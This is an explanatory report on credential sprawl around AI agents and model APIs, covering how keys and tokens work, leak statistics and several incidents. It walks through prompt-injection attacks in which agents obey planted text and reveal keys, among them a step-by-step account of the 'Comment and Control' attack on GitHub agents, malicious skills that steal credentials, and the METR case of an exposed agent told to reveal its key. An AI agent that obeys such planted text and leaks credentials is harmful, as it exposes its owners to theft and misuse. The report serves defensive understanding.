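# Credential sprawl and access control for AI agents and model endpoints

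## What are API keys and tokens, and what do they prove?

Software often asks other software to do things. A shop's website asks a payment company to charge a card, and a phone app asks a map service for a route. A service that costs money or guards private data needs to check that the program asking is allowed to use it. A credential (or secret) is any piece of data, such as a key, token or password, that software presents to prove it may use a service. People copy credentials into code, settings files, chat messages and laptops, and over time the copies multiply. Credential sprawl is the spread of credentials to so many places that their owner can't list, monitor or revoke them all.

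Artificial intelligence adds to credential sprawl in two ways. Language model developers sell access through API keys, so anyone with a stolen key can use a model at the key owner's expense. AI agents, which are programs built on these models, also need their own credentials to read a calendar, change code or rent a server.

### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization decides what that caller may do. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines authentication as a process in which the caller proves "possession and control" of something tied to an account. The service infers the caller's identity from that possession, which makes the inference unreliable as soon as a second person has a copy.

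On the web, failing each of the two checks produces a different error code. In the part of the internet standard *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* that covers using tokens, Jones and Hardt (2012) assign code 401 to an expired or revoked token and code 403 to a valid token that does not cover the request. A 401 is like an office badge that no door accepts, while a 403 is like a working badge used at the wrong door.

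### Keys, tokens and the accounts behind them

An API key is a long fixed string that identifies a caller to a service and usually works until someone revokes it. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs.) A developer creates the key on the service's website, copies it, and stores it where a program can read it.

Access tokens were developed so that people would not have to share passwords with outside programs. A person who wanted one company's program to fetch data from another company used to give the program their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the main document of the standard, lists the problems this caused. The program had to store the password, typically in readable form, and it gained far more access to the account than it needed. The owner could revoke that access only by changing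 the password, which shut out every other program too.

OAuth lets an application use a token instead of a user's password. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in at an authorization server, which the photo site trusts, and approves the request. The server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime. Scope is the list of actions and data that a credential permits. The printing service never sees her password, and she can end its access without affecting anything else.

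An access token can be short-lived because a program can use a second credential, called a refresh token, to get a new one. In the sample reply in Jones and Hardt's document, the access token expires after one hour and comes with a refresh token. The program sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, which returns a new access token. A thief who also steals the refresh token may be able to keep getting new access tokens after the first expires.

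The access token in that reply is a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it, with no further proof of identity. API keys work the same way. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has callers send the key in the same request field as any other bearer token.

Behind each credential stands an account. Anthropic's *Authentication* guide for the Claude API distinguishes three kinds of key:

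- A personal key acts as one member of the customer's organisation and stops working when that person loses access.
- A service account key acts as a service account, an account that exists for a program and has no person behind it. It stops working when an administrator archives the account.
- A workspace key, the oldest kind, acts as no one. It belongs to a workspace, a subdivision of the customer's organisation, and it keeps working after its creator has left the company.

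A credential stops working when it expires or is revoked. Its expiry date is fixed in advance. Anthropic offers 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days, 30 days, a custom period or "Never", and a customer can set a maximum for its staff. Revocation takes effect immediately or almost immediately. OpenAI's *API Overview* puts the delay at a few seconds for keys to OpenAI's models. Rotation replaces a credential with a new one. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* tells customers to create the new key, move their applications to it, check that it works and only then revoke the old one. An owner who has lost track of which applications use a key can't be sure of having moved them all.

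### One request to a model endpoint

A model endpoint is the network address at which a model accepts requests. Suppose that a firm's program wants Claude to summarise a letter. It sends Anthropic's endpoint a message of roughly this form:

```
POST /v1/messages
Authorization: Bearer <the firm's key>
anthropic-version: 2026-10-21

{ the name of the model, and the letter to summarise }
```

The second line carries the key. Anthropic's server uses it to find the organisation and workspace the key belongs to. If the key has expired, the server returns a 401 error. If the key is valid and covers the workspace, the model runs, the firm pays for the usage, and the server returns the summary. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, the reply comes with a request ID and the IDs of the key's organisation and workspace.

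These checks establish whether the key exists, whether it still works and what it covers, but nothing in the message establishes which person or machine sent it. A stranger who finds the key on a public web page can send the same lines and get the same service at the firm's expense. If the key is an employee's personal key, the service treats the stranger's requests as that employee's. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on the identity of AI agents, states that bearer tokens and static API keys "do not prove identity".

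The request does give the server one piece of information about the sender, the network address it came from. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer an optional setting that lets a customer list approved addresses, and OpenAI then rejects requests from any other address, even with a valid key. This suits a server with a fixed address better than a laptop that moves between home and office, and it does not stop a thief working from the customer's own machines. A sender-constrained token is tied more closely to its rightful user because it works only with a private key that the user holds.

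### Agents, MCP, skills and gateways

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools such as a shell (a program that carries out typed commands), a browser or other services. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent receives instructions, passes them to the model, fetches tools and data for the model, and returns the results. The loop may repeat several times before the agent acts or answers. Many of the tools require a credential.

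The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent one such connection, such as to a company's calendar or code repository. Booth and colleagues note that MCP has adopted OAuth as its main way to authorize agents, which should mean tokens with a scope and a lifetime. Many MCP servers still don't use OAuth, however. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% needed credentials. About 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, which are much the same thing, and 8.5% used OAuth. The analysis covers only servers with published code, so private ones inside companies may differ.

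A skill is a package of written instructions and code that adds an ability to an agent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* that the software running the agent places the instructions in the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next step. The model then follows the instructions and runs the skill's scripts. Skills usually come from public code stores and community collections, where no one systematically checks how they handle credentials.

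An AI gateway is a server that passes requests to several model providers and holds the keys for them. A firm's programs then need only a credential for the gateway. This reduces the number of copies of each provider's key and puts all the keys in one place.

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. This can work because the model reads its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text in the same context, with no reliable boundary between them. According to Ganesan, a coding agent's routine work includes reading bug reports, the titles of proposed changes, README files and the source code of other people's libraries. Outsiders write much of this text, and an attacker whose text steers the agent can misuse the agent's credentials without obtaining a copy of them.

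### Where an agent's credentials sit

People usually first store a key in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to each program it starts. OpenAI recommends this for its keys because it keeps them out of source code, which people share. On Mac and Linux, though, OpenAI instructs users to write the key into a startup file in their home directory, so the key is still stored in plain text.

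Configuration files also hold credentials. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists the default locations where its software looks for them, including a file named "credentials" in a fixed folder of the user's home directory. Because the location is fixed, malicious programs on the machine can find the file as easily as legitimate ones.

Command-line logins leave credentials behind as well. A developer types a command, approves the login in a browser, and the program stores a token for next time. According to Anthropic's *Authentication* page, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stores its credentials in the encrypted Keychain on a Mac and in a file on Linux and Windows. On Linux, the file's permissions let only the user's own account read it. For unattended jobs, another command creates a token that lasts a year and prints it on the screen for the user to store. Claude Code can take its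 credential for the model from any of seven ranked sources, not counting any credentials for outside tools.

The last place a credential can end up is the model's own context. Chen and colleagues describe how a script prints a key during debugging and the agent software passes everything the script prints back to the model. A later question or an injected instruction can then make the model reveal the key.

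### Ambient authority

The protection on the Linux credentials file keeps out other users of the machine, but not programs that the owner runs. Those programs have what security researchers call ambient authority. They inherit every permission of the owner's account, and no one has to approve their use of any particular credential.

Chen and colleagues apply the term to skills. Many agents run directly on the user's machine, so a skill installed to format spreadsheets can also read the environment variables, open the cloud credentials file and send data over the network. Some other designs pass each tool call through a separate layer that checks whether the agent is allowed to make it.

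Ganesan lists the credentials a coding agent typically inherits on a developer's machine. They include an SSH key, which opens remote computers, a login to a cloud provider, and a personal access token for GitHub, the site where much of the world's code is kept. The agent also inherits a token for npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and could use it to publish software in the developer's name. It may have all this access even when the developer only wants help with one function in one file.

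People have lived with ambient authority in ordinary programs for decades. An ordinary program mostly does what its author wrote, so a cautious user can decide in advance whether to trust it. An agent chooses its actions while it runs, partly based on text from strangers. Ganesan adds that agents start other programs that the agents' own safeguards do not observe, and that they act faster than a person can check. NIST's blog post describes a separate accountability problem: an agent working from a user's local account can impersonate that user, and the organisation may find it hard to show afterwards who did what.

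### What decides the harm of a leak

The harm from a leaked credential depends on three quantities:

- Time to first use is the time between the leak and a stranger's first use of the credential.
- The exposure window is the time between the leak and the moment the credential stops working.
- Reach is everything the credential opens, whether data, actions or money.

A stranger can do harm with a leaked key only by using it during the exposure window. Suppose a key leaks at noon, a thief first uses it at 12:10, and the owner revokes it at 5:00, giving the thief four hours and fifty minutes of access. If the thief runs a model at the owner's expense, the loss grows roughly with the length of that access. If the thief wants a customer list, a single request may be enough, in which case revoking the key at 1:00 would not have prevented the loss.

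Expiry limits how long a leaked credential can be used. A one-hour access token that leaks halfway through its life works for another thirty minutes, while an API key with its expiry set to "Never" has no time limit. NIST's glossary similarly distinguishes short-term secrets, which help an attacker for a limited period, from long-term ones, which let the attacker impersonate the owner until someone resets them. Revocation at OpenAI takes seconds, so for nearly all the time that a leaked long-lived key remains usable there, the owner has not noticed the leak or has not acted on it.

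The scope of a credential, meaning what it permits, varies as widely as its lifetime and independently of it. Claude Code's token lasts a year but can make only model requests. Ganesan reviews a 2025 incident in which a single GitHub token gave access to every code repository its user could open. Scope can also include spending. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, warns that anyone holding a leaked key with no credit limit can spend the account's entire balance, including automatic top-ups. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, recommends limiting both the lifetime and the scope of tokens. Limiting scope follows the rule of least privilege, under which a credential should permit only what the current task needs.

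## How do keys leak, and how often?

In most of the leaks researchers have counted, someone accidentally exposed a key by copying a file that contained it to a place where more people could read it. GitHub is the easiest of these places to study. Programmers keep each project there in a repository, a folder that also stores its past versions, and add changes in batches called commits. Anyone can read a public repository, so a programmer who commits code containing a key to one has published the key.

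### Code commits

Meli, McNiece and Reaves published the first large measurement of these leaks, *How Bad Can It Git?*, in 2019. They looked for 15 types of API key and 4 types of private key with formats so distinctive that a random string would hardly ever match. For example, an Amazon key ID starts with AKIA. They queried GitHub's search engine for new files for nearly six months from October 2017 and scanned a snapshot of 13% of open-source repositories. After filtering out made-up examples, they had 201,642 different secrets from more than 100,000 repositories. Google API keys were the largest group, at 85,311.

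Meli and colleagues examined a sample of 240 keys in context and estimated that 89% of the full set were sensitive, meaning that the owner had leaked them unintentionally and was at risk. They never tried any of the keys, since even a test could cost the owner money. The sample held only Amazon keys and RSA private keys, so the estimate assumes that other types were sensitive at the same rate. The search also left out passwords, which have no fixed format, and the keys of most services, so the real number of leaks was probably much higher than the number found.

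Inexperience explained little of the leakage, since the developers behind the leaking repositories differed only slightly in experience and activity from those behind about 100,000 randomly chosen repositories. Some services require both an ID and a separate secret, but this didn't help much either. For every such service, at least 80% of the newly committed files that contained one part also contained another within five lines.

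GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports the largest current count, 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets (secrets written directly into files) in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding secrets, monitors these commits continuously. Some of its detectors recognise the key formats of particular services. Generic detectors, which supplied about 45% of the 2025 total, look for random-looking strings in a context that suggests a password or key, and a machine-learning filter then removes likely false alarms. GitGuardian re-ran its improved filter on data back to 2021 to make the years comparable, and it left out repositories with extreme leak rates.

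GitGuardian's total includes 1,275,105 secrets for AI services, up 81% in a year. Of these, 113,000 are keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer. AI services still made up only about 4.5% of all the secrets found. They account directly for about 8% of the year's increase, or roughly 570,000 of about 7.3 million additional secrets.

The 81% is less certain than the 34%. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, so some secrets it would once have classed as generic now count as belonging to a named service. It also reports that AI secrets make up 3.4% of those found by its service-specific detectors, which works out to about 540,000. The larger figure must include other secrets or follow a different counting rule, but GitGuardian doesn't explain the difference.

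### Secrets per commit

The number of public commits grew faster than the number of secrets. GitGuardian counted 1.94 billion commits in 2025, up 42.7%. Working backwards from the two growth rates gives approximate figures for 2024:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New secrets | 21.4 million | 28.65 million | +34% |
| Public commits | 1.36 billion | 1.94 billion | +42.7% |
| Secrets per 1,000 commits | 15.7 | 14.8 | −6% |

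The last row is 1.34 divided by 1.427, or 0.939. The average number of secrets added per commit therefore fell by about 6% in 2025. The total rose because people committed much more code.

A commit is a rough unit, since it can be one line or ten thousand, and a 6% change could come from a shift in what people commit. GitGuardian itself reports that the number of secrets per repository has been stable for years, which it credits partly to push protection, a GitHub feature that blocks an upload when it recognises a key. Truffle Security, which makes the scanner TruffleHog, estimates in *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) that push protection roughly halves the rate at which the credentials it recognises reach public code. Push protection doesn't recognise the format of 51.8% of the working credentials that Truffle Security found.

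The falling rate suggests that programmers' habits or tools have improved. But the extra 7.3 million leaked secrets still put their owners at risk, and a thief searching GitHub has more to find than a year earlier.

### Code written with an agent

GitGuardian also reports that 3.2% of commits naming Claude Code as co-author leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of public commits in general. The gap was widest in August, when Claude Code commits contained 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for commits by humans alone. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, which matched the human rate. Meanwhile, the number of Claude Code commits had grown from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December.

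The yearly rate of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, is higher than any of the monthly rates. A yearly average can't exceed its highest month, so the yearly and monthly figures must use different counts. The 1.5% baseline also looks like secrets per commit (28.65 million divided by 1.94 billion) rather than the share of commits that contain a secret, so a single commit with ten keys would count ten times. The data support only a rough conclusion that the rate about doubled over the year and was level by December.

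The comparison doesn't control for commit length. From April onward, Claude Code commits averaged about twice as many lines as others, so the rate per line may have been similar. It also doesn't control for the type of project or the person. A web application that calls five paid services needs more keys than a mathematics library, and new programmers may be both more likely to use an agent and more likely to paste in a key. A human also usually decides what to commit. GitGuardian warns that the gap "should not be read as a simple tool failure".

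A separate comparison found partly opposite results. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed changes that a project's owners can review before accepting) from five coding agents and from humans. Apparent hardcoded credentials appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the humans'. The agents' rates differed widely, with Claude Code at 3.3% and both OpenAI's Codex and Cursor at 0.5%. Code written by agents therefore doesn't consistently leak more than code written by humans. Claude Code had a higher rate than humans in both datasets, but neither comparison separates the tool's effect from the effects of who chooses it and which projects they use it for. Agents can also leak keys through routes of their own, such as MCP configuration files and skills.

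### Deleted commits

A programmer who notices a key in a public commit will usually delete it and commit again. This removes the key from the current version but leaves it in the history, where anyone can look it up. Meli and colleagues checked the repositories whose owners had removed a secret this way and found that none had rewritten the history to remove the original commit.

Rewriting a repository's history to remove a key is laborious and may not work. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that the old commit can survive in other people's copies of the repository, in GitHub's cached pages and in pull requests that refer to it. The owner can't delete other people's copies, and a colleague with an old one can accidentally restore the key during routine work. GitHub therefore tells owners to revoke or rotate the key first, and says this may be enough.

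Brizinov, in *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets*, looked at commits since 2020 that developers had tried to erase, and found thousands of secrets that still worked. One was a token with administrator access to every repository of Istio, an open-source networking project that Google and IBM use. A developer had committed it along with personal settings files. Istio's team revoked the token soon after Brizinov reported it.

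### Packages and container images

Keys also leak inside published software. A container image bundles a program with everything it needs to run, so that it behaves the same on any machine. Many people share their images on Docker Hub, a public library. Dahlmanns and Decker (2023), in *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, analysed 337,171 images from Docker Hub and thousands of private registries and found secrets in 8.5% of them. Most were private keys (52,107) rather than API secrets (3,158). The researchers also found 275,269 internet hosts that identified themselves with leaked private keys, which shows that some of the keys were in active use.

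AI keys have since become common in images. *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* (Morag, 2025) found 10,456 images with exposed keys among those uploaded in November 2025. Almost 4,000 of the keys were for AI services. Morag works for Flare, which sells a service for detecting such leaks. The result is a count rather than a rate, so it can't show whether images have become more likely to contain exposed keys since 2023.

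Morag explains that keys commonly leak when a programmer uploads an image that contains them. During development, the programmer keeps the project's keys in a file named ".env", which may hold dozens of them. The command that builds the image copies the whole project folder, including that file. In some cases, a freelancer or employee uploaded a company's keys to a personal account, which the company's security staff had no reason to monitor.

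The same hidden files leak through extensions for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. *Dismantling a Critical Supply Chain Risk in VSCode Extension Marketplaces*, by the security company Wiz, reports more than 550 working secrets in over 500 extensions. The ".env" files were an especially common source, and during 2025 Wiz saw more leaks through the configuration files of AI tools. More than a hundred of the secrets were tokens that let their holder publish a new version of the extension, which the editor would by default install automatically on users' machines. Microsoft revoked the leaked tokens for its own marketplace and began checking extensions for secrets.

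### Internal repositories, chat and tickets

Staff are less careful with code that only colleagues can see. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored in 2025, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The internal repositories presumably belong to its customers, who may not be typical companies. Public GitHub also contains many small personal projects that never needed a key, which would widen the gap even if everyone were equally careful.

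Companies sometimes expose internal code by mistake. GitGuardian searched the internet for companies' own GitLab servers (GitLab is software for hosting repositories) and container registries that were open to anyone. It found 80,000 credentials, of which about 10,000 worked. *28,000 Exposed Git Repositories Leak Credentials* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported a similar discovery in August 2026, which included active credentials for AWS, OpenAI, GitHub and the payment company Stripe.

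Code scanners miss the keys that people share in chat, tickets and documents. Of the internal incidents that GitGuardian recorded in 2025, 28% occurred only in systems such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, 68% occurred only in code, and 4% involved a secret that appeared in both. When a service fails at night, for example, an engineer may paste a password into the chat so that a colleague can log in, and the message stays there afterwards. Using its own risk score, GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the incidents outside code as critical, compared with 43.7% of those in code.

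### Web pages and apps

A browser needs a copy of a page's code to run it, so every visitor to a website receives any key the code contains. This can happen even if the key was never in the repository. Developers are usually advised to keep keys in environment variables, but the build tool that combines a site's scripts into one compact file, called a bundle, may write the variable's value into that file before release. A scanner that reads only the repository will miss the exposed key.

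Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched the home pages of about 10 million websites as they appeared to a visitor in September 2025. They found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI. JavaScript files held 84% of the exposures, and 62% of those were in bundles. The 1,748 credentials appeared on 9,804 websites, partly because thousands of sites loaded the same script, containing the same credential, from one outside company.

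Some of these credentials gave broad access. The 119 GitHub tokens in the set could be used to access 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. An AWS credential belonging to a bank that regulators consider critical to the global financial system gave full control of several of the bank's cloud services.

Ordinary checks before release don't reliably stop keys from leaking. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) tested about 2,000 web applications at one organisation with its permission. Of these, 113 (5.65%) exposed working credentials that the organisation's secret scanning had missed. Gorijala then ran nine scanners on 194 credentials from these applications, and 27 went undetected by all nine. The organisation relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

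Phone apps leak in a similar way, because users download the whole program. Chen and colleagues cite a study that found 84,491 leaked credentials in 413,775 mini-apps, small programs that run inside a larger app such as WeChat. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) reports 829,580 secrets in 682 open-source Android projects, 19.2% of those scanned. About 97% of these secrets matched a generic pattern for API keys, and nobody checked whether they worked.

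### Detected keys and working keys

A scanner flags strings that look like credentials, but services may accept only about one in a thousand of them. Demir and colleagues scanned for credentials and found about 2 million candidates. They tested each one with a harmless request to the service that would have issued it, such as asking which account a key belongs to, and 0.09% worked.

Most of the matches that didn't work had never been credentials. The scanner's pattern for GitHub tokens matched any string of 40 characters of a certain kind, and web pages are full of such strings, so it produced 1.9 million false alarms. Where a service uses a more distinctive format, a match is usually a real key, though often one that no longer works. Of 1,037 OpenAI keys, 181 worked, and Demir and colleagues attribute the other failures to revoked or replaced keys. Of the keys for Telegram, the messaging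 service, 85% worked.

Testing misses credentials that work only inside a company's network, and for many services no safe test exists. GitGuardian has 1.3 million secrets that it can't test, and it rates 17,000 of them as critical. Conversely, it judges about 10% of working secrets to be nearly harmless, for example because they open only a test account.

Truffle Security has the largest count of leaked credentials confirmed to work. It scanned 224 million public repositories from a collection assembled for training language models, then tested the credentials it found in July 2026, and 543,699 worked. This count and GitGuardian's 28.65 million cover different code and periods, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give the share of leaked keys that work. The collection ended in August 2025 and holds only the latest version of each repository's main branch, so it misses newer keys and those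 deleted from the code. It also goes back many years, while GitGuardian's figure covers one, so Truffle Security's count includes many old keys that nobody ever revoked.

GitGuardian, Truffle Security, Flare and Wiz all sell products that address the problem they measure. That doesn't make their counts false, and GitGuardian published the December figures that undercut its own headline about Claude Code. But sellers can choose which accurate figures to emphasize. GitGuardian leads with a 34% rise, while its own data also show a 6% fall per commit. It also argues that companies should not put off dealing with secrets just because they can't test them. This is sensible advice for private keys, but it also suits a company whose total includes many untested secrets. Outsiders can't recount that total without GitGuardian's detectors and data. The academic studies confirm that keys leak through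 all the main public routes, but they don't independently check the yearly growth.

### Google keys that gained access to Gemini

All these counts treat a string as either secret or harmless at the time of the scan. Google's API keys went from harmless to secret after they were published. For more than a decade, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Maps were not secrets. A key of this type identified the project to bill, and Google's Maps instructions had developers paste it into the public code of their web pages.

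Leon's post for Truffle Security, *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, showed how a Google API key that was safe to publish could become sensitive. Google used the same key format for its AI model, Gemini, as for services such as Maps, and a new key worked by default for every service enabled in its project. Suppose a shop put a Maps key on its website in 2022, and three years later one of its developers enabled Gemini in the same project. The Maps key would then also work for Gemini, and Google would send no warning. Anyone who copied the key from the website could run the model at the shop's expense and read files the shop had uploaded to Gemini.

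Leon searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys with this access. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google. One of Google's own keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. When Truffle Security reported the problem in November 2025, Google first replied that the behaviour was intended, but reclassified the report as a bug a week later, after seeing examples from its own websites.

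The reach of these keys grew while they were public, so a developer who checked every key on the day it was published would have found nothing to fix. Demir and colleagues did not include Google among their 14 services. Meli and colleagues found 85,311 Google keys on GitHub in 2018, more than any other type. It is unknown how many of them later gained access to Gemini, because that depends on whether the owner restricted the key and whether they enabled Gemini in the same project.

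Google has since changed the design. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Gemini began rejecting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026, and Google planned to stop accepting all keys of the old type by September. The replacement keys work only for Gemini by default and belong to a service account. The change separates Maps keys from Gemini keys, but other companies can create the same problem if they add AI to an existing service and let old keys access the new feature.

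## How do AI agents leak the credentials they hold?

Agents can leak credentials by copying a file to the wrong place, as people did in most of the leaks described so far, but they can also leak them through the model's context. When an agent runs a program that prints a key, the key enters the context, and the model can then repeat it in an answer, a code comment or a request to another service. If a person ran the same program, the key would usually go no further than their screen. An attacker can get the model to reveal the key with a question or a planted instruction, without any access to the machine.

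### Leaks through skills

Chen and colleagues measured how often skills leak credentials. In February 2026 they took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a large public marketplace that listed 170,226 current and older skills, and drew 17,022 of them at random. They call the sampling stratified, which would mean drawing separately from different groups of skills, but they name no groups and their method section describes a plain random draw. The sample is large enough that chance matters little either way. They found leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. This suggests that about 5,200 skills in the whole marketplace would fail the same tests, with a likely range of 2.7% to 3.4% of all skills.

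Each stage of testing cut the number of suspects:

| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 17,022 |
| Search for words and key formats linked to credentials | 8,679 |
| Static analysis, which examines a skill without running it | 3,156 |
| Sandbox test, which runs the skill in an isolated environment | 1,427 |
| Review by three of the researchers | 520 |

The static analysis looked for code that printed a credential, wrote it to a file or sent it over the network. It also searched the written instructions for sentences about sending or storing credentials, and for phrases typical of prompt injection.

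In the sandbox, Claude Code ran each skill with fake credentials that carried a unique marker, so the researchers could trace any leak to its source. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task based on its description, and three times with outside content that contained a planted instruction to reveal the key. A skill went on to review if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one run with a planted instruction.

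The reviewers then compared each skill's behavior with its documentation. They cleared 907 skills that had sent a credential only where their stated purpose required it. Of the other 520, they judged 437 to be carelessly written and 83 to be malicious. These 520 skills had 1,708 separate issues in total.

Most of the careless leaks came from debugging. A developer adds a line that prints a token to check that the login worked, then forgets to remove the line before publishing. Such leaks made up 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in careless skills, or 73.5%. Their share of all 1,708 issues was lower, at 59%, because the malicious skills mostly did other things. One skill for Google's office software printed both the access token and the refresh token, so an agent running it has both in its context.

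Other skills leaked credentials through more familiar mistakes. Developers had written credentials directly into 107 of them. Another 77 stored credentials insecurely, for example by passing a password as part of a typed command, which other programs on the machine can read. One skill wrote a private key for signing Mac software to a temporary folder that every account on the computer can open.

Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in the commit messages of 72% of the cases with hardcoded credentials, and suggest that coding assistants spread the habit. But they give no figure for skills without hardcoded credentials, which may show signs of AI assistance just as often, so the 72% figure alone can't show whether AI makes the mistake more likely.

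The malicious skills hid theft behind an ordinary purpose. One offered weather forecasts while its code read the user's credentials file and sent the contents to an attacker. Many honest skills fetch forecasts or read a credentials file, so neither the description nor the code is enough on its own to reveal the theft. Chen and colleagues report that 76.3% of the 520 cases required reading the instructions and the code together, which ordinary secret scanners don't do.

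### What "exploitable" means in the skills study

Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 affected skills (89.6%) were exploitable, meaning that they leaked a credential through at least one channel while running. The sandbox credentials were fake, so the figure shows that a leak can happen, not that anyone has stolen a real key this way. The other 54 skills had credentials written into their published code but leaked nothing while running. If those credentials work, they are the easiest to steal, because a thief only has to read the file.

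The paper also says the 466 leaked during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with its own sandbox results. Of the 520 skills, only 283 leaked regularly with no attacker involved. The other 237 leaked in at most one of their three ordinary runs and reached the review only because planted text made them leak. "Normal execution" must therefore include runs in which a skill did its usual job while reading an attacker's text.

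Removing a hardcoded credential from a skill's repository did not remove it from forks, which are copies of the repository under other people's accounts and do not pick up deletions from the original. After developers had removed credentials from 107 repositories, the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues report that 91.6% of developers fixed the problem, which would be 98 of the 107. They call the credentials in the forks active but describe no test of them.

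The 3.1% could be too low because the code analysis loses track of a key once a program copies it into another variable, and each test stopped after two minutes. The researchers also tested only one marketplace and one agent. They don't report how many people installed the affected skills, so the study can't show how many users were at risk.

### An agent that revealed its key when asked

In March 2026 an attacker stole a working key from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, by asking an agent for the key (METR, 2026).

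A METR researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately put the server on the public internet, behind a Google login, and had "vibe-coded" the application that controlled the agents, meaning that an AI wrote it with little human checking. When the login check broke, the application let everyone in and gave no warning. For several days, anyone who found the address could use the agents.

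METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites, such as the public log of website security certificates, for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then told an agent to reveal its API key, and added an SSH key to the server to get back in later. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used model credits worth about $600,000. METR did not lose this money, because the model's developer had given it the credits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that the sum is the commercial value of the usage.

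METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed:

- Its staff were used to heavy usage. METR runs large evaluations, often on unreleased models, and these produce many odd error messages, including false warnings that a caller has exceeded its limit.
- Its internal dashboard did not show every user the requests that the model's developer had refused for exceeding the limit.
- METR was not paying for the credits, so it had no budget to overrun, and at the time it couldn't set a spending limit on a key of this kind.

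A paying customer would probably have received an alarming bill well before the three weeks ended. METR eventually worked out that the extra usage did not come from any evaluation and traced it to the server. It replaced every credential there, wiped the researcher's laptop and told the model's developer. It has since added spending alerts where it can and now reviews applications before researchers put them on the internet. The stolen key gave access only to public models, and METR ranks such keys among its less sensitive credentials.

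The broken login would have been a serious fault in any application, but it is more dangerous in an agent that can run commands. A visitor to an ordinary website can use only the functions its author built, while a visitor to such an agent can have it run commands on the server, including ones that look up the server's credentials.

### Comment and Control

An attacker who can't log in or talk to an agent can still steal its credentials. Security researcher Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed this using a method named Comment and Control. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the method worked on three agents that run on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

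All three can work through GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs. A project might have an agent check each proposed change for security flaws, for example. The job needs a key for the model and usually a GitHub token, and both sit in the environment where the agent runs. The attack then takes four steps:

1. An outsider proposes a change or reports a bug, and puts instructions for the agent in the title or a comment.
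2. The job starts and the agent reads the text.
3. The agent follows the instructions and collects credentials from its own environment.
4. The agent posts the credentials in a public comment or writes them to the job's log, where the outsider reads them.

The attacker needs no server, because the instructions and the stolen keys both travel through GitHub. The Anthropic and Google agents start without any action from anyone on the project. Copilot starts only when someone assigns it the bug report, but the researchers hid their instructions in a part of the report that GitHub doesn't display, so that person would see nothing wrong.

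The companies confirmed the findings and paid small rewards, including $100 from Anthropic and $500 from GitHub. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of them published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, the public ID that security tools use to track a known flaw. Anthropic had received the report in October 2025 and rated the flaw critical. Without an advisory, projects still running old versions of these agents had no obvious way to learn they were exposed.

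The fixes were narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google added more protective instructions to the agent's prompt but left its tools unchanged. Anthropic blocked a single command instead of limiting the agent to the tools a security review needs. Guan thinks the attack would still work on Anthropic's agent with different wording, but did not try the full attack after the fix. GitHub classified the problem as a known design limitation.

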